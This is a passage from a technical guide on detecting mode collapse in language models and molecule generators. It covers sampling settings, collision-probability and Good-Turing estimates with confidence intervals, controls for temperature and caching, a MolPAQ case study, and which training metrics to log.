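2. Choose prompts with several good answers, and confirm that each has at least two.
3. Fix the temperature, the length limit and every other sampling setting.
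4. Draw repeated samples for each prompt, each in a new conversation.
5. Discard the failures and record how many there were.
6. Estimate how concentrated the remaining outputs are, with an interval.
7. Compare the estimate with the reference model, earlier checkpoints and, where they exist, human or enumerated answers, all at equal quality.

### Setting up the samples

Grouping the outputs again by a coarser rule shows whether the result depends on trivial distinctions. For graph colouring, d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated their analysis after merging colourings that differ only by a swap of two colour names.

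Sampling settings should leave the model's own probabilities unchanged, which for a language model means a temperature of 1 and no removal of unlikely tokens. Reasoning settings can also affect how varied the answers are. When d'Aliberti and colleagues turned off explicit reasoning, the chance that two correct answers differed rose from 0.154 to 0.364 for Grok 4.3 but fell from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

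Some services accept a setting but ignore it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests to that model still succeed if they include a temperature. The temperature has no effect, though, so a developer who compared temperatures of 0 and 1 would be testing the same setting twice.

A test for collapse should count refusals separately from answers, because refusals tend to look alike. On the second level of the Python task, Claude Opus 5 refused 1,021 of 1,024 requests with the benchmark's prompt and none with a more direct prompt. Counting those refusals as answers would have made the model seem almost completely collapsed. The average should exclude prompts with fewer than two successful answers instead of counting them as zero.

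### When every sample is the same

Suppose a model gives the same answer 60 times. It may still have other answers that the samples missed. If those answers have a total probability of p, the chance of missing all of them in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 60 samples, the other answers therefore hold at most about 5% of the probability, at 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 samples.

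Medical researchers use the same *rule of three* for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and warns that seeing no cases does not prove that a treatment is harmless. For eight samples, the rule gives 37.5% and the exact formula gives 31%, so eight identical answers are weak evidence that a model gives only one answer.

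Sixty identical answers are strong evidence that the model's probability is concentrated on one mode. If that mode has at least 95% of the probability, the collision probability is at least 0.90 and the effective number of modes is at most 1.11. The remaining probability could still be spread over any number of other modes.

### Counting matching pairs

Now suppose that 60 correct answers fall into seven modes, with 28, 20, 7, 2, 1, 1 and 1 members. A mode with n_i members contains n_i(n_i − 1)/2 matching pairs, so the total is

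378 + 190 + 21 + 1 = 590.

Sixty samples form 60 × 59/2 = 1,770 pairs. If 590 of those pairs collide, the estimated collision probability is 590/1,770, or 1/3, and the effective number of modes is the reciprocal, 3. This estimate uses more of the data than the birthday-paradox test, which records only whether a batch contains a duplicate.

Summing the squares of the observed shares would give 0.344 instead of 0.333, because it also counts each sample as a match for itself. The error is larger with fewer samples. For eight answers that are all different, the sum is 0.125, although no two answers match.

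The interval has to allow for the fact that the 1,770 pairs come from only 60 samples. Treating the pairs as independent would put the effective number between 2.8 and 3.2, which is far too precise. A better approximation to the standard error is

2 √[(Σ p_i³ − (Σ p_i²)²) / n],

where p_i is the observed share of mode i. Here it is 0.038, so the 95% interval for the collision probability runs from about 0.26 to 0.41. The effective number is therefore between about 2.5 and 3.9. The formula gives zero when every sample falls in one mode, where the 3/n limit is the right tool, and it is also too small when the modes are almost equally common.

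Most tests cover many prompts. D'Aliberti and colleagues calculate an estimate for each prompt, then average the estimates with equal weight. Pooling all the pairs of correct answers would give easy prompts more weight, because they produce more correct answers. In their plots, they mark an average as well supported only if at least 30 prompts have two or more correct answers, and omit it if fewer than five do.

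To get a confidence interval for the average, a developer can resample whole prompts with replacement many times and measure how much the average varies. The developer should average the match rates across prompts before converting to an effective number, because a prompt with no matching pairs has an estimated effective number of infinity.

A few samples per prompt are often enough to estimate average diversity. When d'Aliberti and colleagues increased the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 for their small trained models, the measured diversity changed by at most 0.010. Finding a model's rare answers takes far more samples. GPT-5.6 Sol still missed many known solutions after 512 samples.

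### Estimating what the samples missed

In the example with seven modes, three of the 60 samples belong to modes that appeared only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* uses this fraction, 3/60 or 5%, as the probability that the next correct answer will fall in a new mode.

The estimate works because modes that appear once are usually about as rare as modes that don't appear at all. On average, the fraction of samples whose mode appears once is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), and the total probability of the unseen modes is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n. These averages differ by at most 1/n. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the method goes back to wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing. The method is most useful for rare items, and observed shares are more accurate for common ones.

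A single estimate can be well off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that, with 95% probability, the error is no larger than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln 80 / n).

This limit is 0.67 for 60 samples, which is too large to be useful, and 0.05 for 10,000 samples. It holds even for the worst possible distribution, so the usual error is much smaller.

The estimate gives the probability of the unseen modes but not their number. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) discusses a simple conversion that divides the number of observed modes by the estimated share of probability they cover. In the example, this gives 7/0.95, or about 7.4 modes. If a thousand rare modes shared the missing 5%, the answer would be far too low. When no mode appears exactly once, the conversion returns the observed count, and when every sample is different, it divides by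 zero.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) predicts how many new items would turn up in a given number of further queries. Its formula uses the number of items seen once, twice, three times and so on.

Good-Turing estimates also depend on independent sampling and on the rule for deciding which outputs count as the same. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the method to language-model outputs and notes both problems. Its samples came in groups from different prompts and runs, so their order was not random. Almost every output was new when near-paraphrases counted as different, but new outputs ran out under a broader rule.

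If all 60 samples are identical, the Good-Turing estimate is zero. The 3/n limit is safer in that case, because it still allows up to 5% for modes the samples missed.

### Comparing models fairly

A model's outputs may be more varied only because the model is less accurate. In the ModeBench tests, the most varied of the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had an average diversity of 0.570, compared with 0.232 for the leading commercial and open models. But it solved only 27% of the problems, while the leading models solved 99%. A fair comparison uses checkpoints with similar accuracy or reward, and only the prompts that both answer correctly at least twice.

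Two models may also have different numbers of correct answers. If a model gave c correct answers, n_j of them in mode j, the expected number of distinct modes in a random set of m correct answers is

Σ [1 − choose(c − n_j, m) / choose(c, m)],

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. For the seven-mode example, a set of eight would contain 3.27 modes on average. That figure is comparable with the average number of modes in eight correct answers from another model, whereas the full count of seven is not.

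When a program has listed the possible answers, an even spread over them is a useful reference point, though a model can't be expected to match it exactly. Human answers are a better standard for tasks such as opinion surveys, where the right distribution is uneven.

### Ruling out other causes

Repetition can also come from a low temperature, a narrow prompt or a cache. The best control is the reference model, run through the same interface with the same settings. The test should include control prompts that normally get varied answers from the reference model, such as a request for a random number. The developer should then repeat the test with a unique tag, such as a serial number, at the start of each request, so that a cache cannot return an earlier response.

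| Cause of the repetition | Reference model, test prompts | Reference model, control prompts | Tested model, test prompts with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
| Narrow prompt | Repeats | Varies | Repeats |
| Cached responses | Repeats | Repeats | Varies |
| Collapsed model | Varies | Varies | Repeats |

Tags can affect the answers as well as the cache, so both models should receive the same kind of tag. For example, irrelevant comments made one of Burton's theorem provers less successful.

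Repetition may have more than one cause. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested whether a low temperature was responsible by sampling their trained Qwen2.5-0.5B models at six temperatures from 0.5 to 2. On graph colouring, the average chance that two correct answers differed never rose above 0.021, compared with 0.562 with replay at a temperature of 1. A low temperature therefore could not explain the repetition.

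The prompt caused part of GPT-5.6 Sol's repetition on the algebra task. But when the researchers removed the advice about the order of operations, the small trained models still solved each problem by only one route, wherever there were enough correct answers to measure variety. This suggests that the small models' repetition came from the models themselves.

Without a reference model, a developer can still vary the temperature, the wording and the tags. These checks can show that a finished model repeats itself for reasons other than the settings, but they can't show which stage of training caused the repetition.

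### A stress test with 50,000 molecules

In *MOLPAQ*, Naqvi and Peng (2026) tested a molecule generator for collapse by drawing 50,000 samples. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a *latent vector*, into a molecule. With random latent vectors, it produced 35,036 unique SMILES strings and 9,180 scaffolds. The average Tanimoto similarity within a moving window of 512 samples was 0.094 and did not drift upward. Naqvi and Peng concluded that there was no measurable mode collapse.

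Only 78.7% of the 50,000 samples, or about 39,350, were valid molecules. If the unique strings are all valid, about 4,314 of the valid samples (11%) repeated an earlier molecule, so the unique fraction is 89%. Dividing the number of unique strings by all 50,000 samples would give 70%, but that would count invalid samples as repeats.

The paper also reports 100% validity and 100% uniqueness, but for a separate set of 10,908 molecules. Naqvi and Peng attribute the higher validity to guidance from target properties, which makes generation easier. They describe a later comparison as using sets of about 11,000 valid and unique molecules, so how they assembled the set may also have contributed.

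The number of repeats adds something that the average similarity could not show. Suppose a generator could make only 100 molecules, all equally likely, and the average similarity between different ones was 0.085. Two samples would be the same molecule 1% of the time, so the overall average would be

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.085 = 0.094,

the same as MolPAQ's. The 35,036 unique strings rule this out.

However, the published counts do not show how the repeats were distributed. If 4,314 molecules appeared twice each, the estimated effective number of molecules would be about 179,000. If a single molecule accounted for all the repeats, it would make up 11% of the valid samples, and the effective number would be 83. A list of how often each molecule appeared would be enough to estimate the actual effective number.

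Each scaffold accounts for 3.8 of the unique molecules on average, so many of them share a ring structure with others. The scaffold count would be the same if one scaffold made up 77% of the valid samples and the other 9,179 appeared once each, which would give an effective number of 1.7. The low average similarity makes this unlikely, because molecules with the same rings usually share several features.

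Some of these scaffolds may be of little use to a chemist. In the separate set of 10,908 molecules, filtering by drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and fat solubility reduced the number of scaffolds from 2,907 to 1,145. The stress test did not calculate ease of synthesis, so the same filter cannot be applied to its 9,180 scaffolds.

Using random latent vectors also limits what the test can show. In MolPAQ, the adversarial training and the chemistry reward adjust only the *conditioner*, a network that turns target properties into latent vectors, and random vectors appear to bypass it. The test therefore provides evidence about the rest of the generator, but not about whether reward training narrowed the range of molecules that users get when they request particular properties.

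A better test for collapse would fix the target properties and sample repeatedly. In another experiment, Naqvi and Peng generated 512 molecules for each of nine targets. They reported how well the molecules matched the targets but not how many were repeats.

### Signals to log during training

The full test is too expensive to run after every update. Developers can log four cheaper signals and investigate when one of them changes.

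| Signal | Possible sign of collapse | Innocent cause | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | It falls steadily | The model makes fewer mistakes | Count the modes among correct answers |
| Unique fraction per batch | It falls while the group size stays the same | More of the prompts have only one good answer | Repeat the count on fixed prompts with several known answers |
| Spread of rewards within a group | Most groups have no spread | The problems are too easy or too hard | See whether the answers in those groups are the same |
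| Divergence from the reference model | It rises sharply | The model has learned a new format or skill | Sample both models on the same prompts |

TRL, an open-source library for training language models, already records three of these measures. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the spread of rewards and KL divergence among its metrics for GRPO, and also describes a metric for token entropy.

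Entropy is an ambiguous test for collapse. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* points out that the same fall in entropy can come from removing errors or from losing correct solutions. Suppose two trained models each have an entropy of 0.69 nats over whole answers. One chooses evenly between two solutions and always words each the same way, while the other has only one solution, which it words in two ways equally often. A rise in entropy doesn't rule out collapse either, because entropy can increase while a model spreads probability over invalid outputs, as *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes.

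Testers should calculate the fraction of unique answers separately for each prompt, then average it over the batch, because variety across prompts can hide repetition within each one. For long answers, they also need a rule for counting paraphrases as the same answer.

verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), a guide for developers who train image generators with Flow-GRPO, recommends tracking the share of groups in which every output has the same reward. A share that stays above about 0.5 suggests that the rewards have reached their ceiling or that the problems are too easy or too hard. The average spread of rewards usually falls before the share gets this high, so it gives an earlier warning.

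Neither figure measures variety directly, since different correct answers earn the same reward. Answers can also be repetitive in groups whose rewards vary. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 36% of the groups on the algebra task contained both correct and incorrect answers, the highest share of the five tasks. Yet the trained model's correct answers to each problem were almost always the same.

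KL divergence from the reference model can be larger for a harmless change than for a complete collapse. If the reference model splits its answers evenly between 1 and 2, a policy that always answers 1 has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the reference model uses the required format only 1% of the time, learning to use it every time produces a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even if the mix of answers stays the same. Hugging Face notes that TRL records the divergence only when the KL penalty is switched on, so a developer who trains without the penalty has to calculate it separately.

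Bajaj notes that the divergence can level off even while a model collapses. Running a small version of the full test at regular intervals can catch such a collapse. For example, D'Aliberti and colleagues drew 32 answers to each of 128 test problems after every half pass through the training data, and did not train on those answers.
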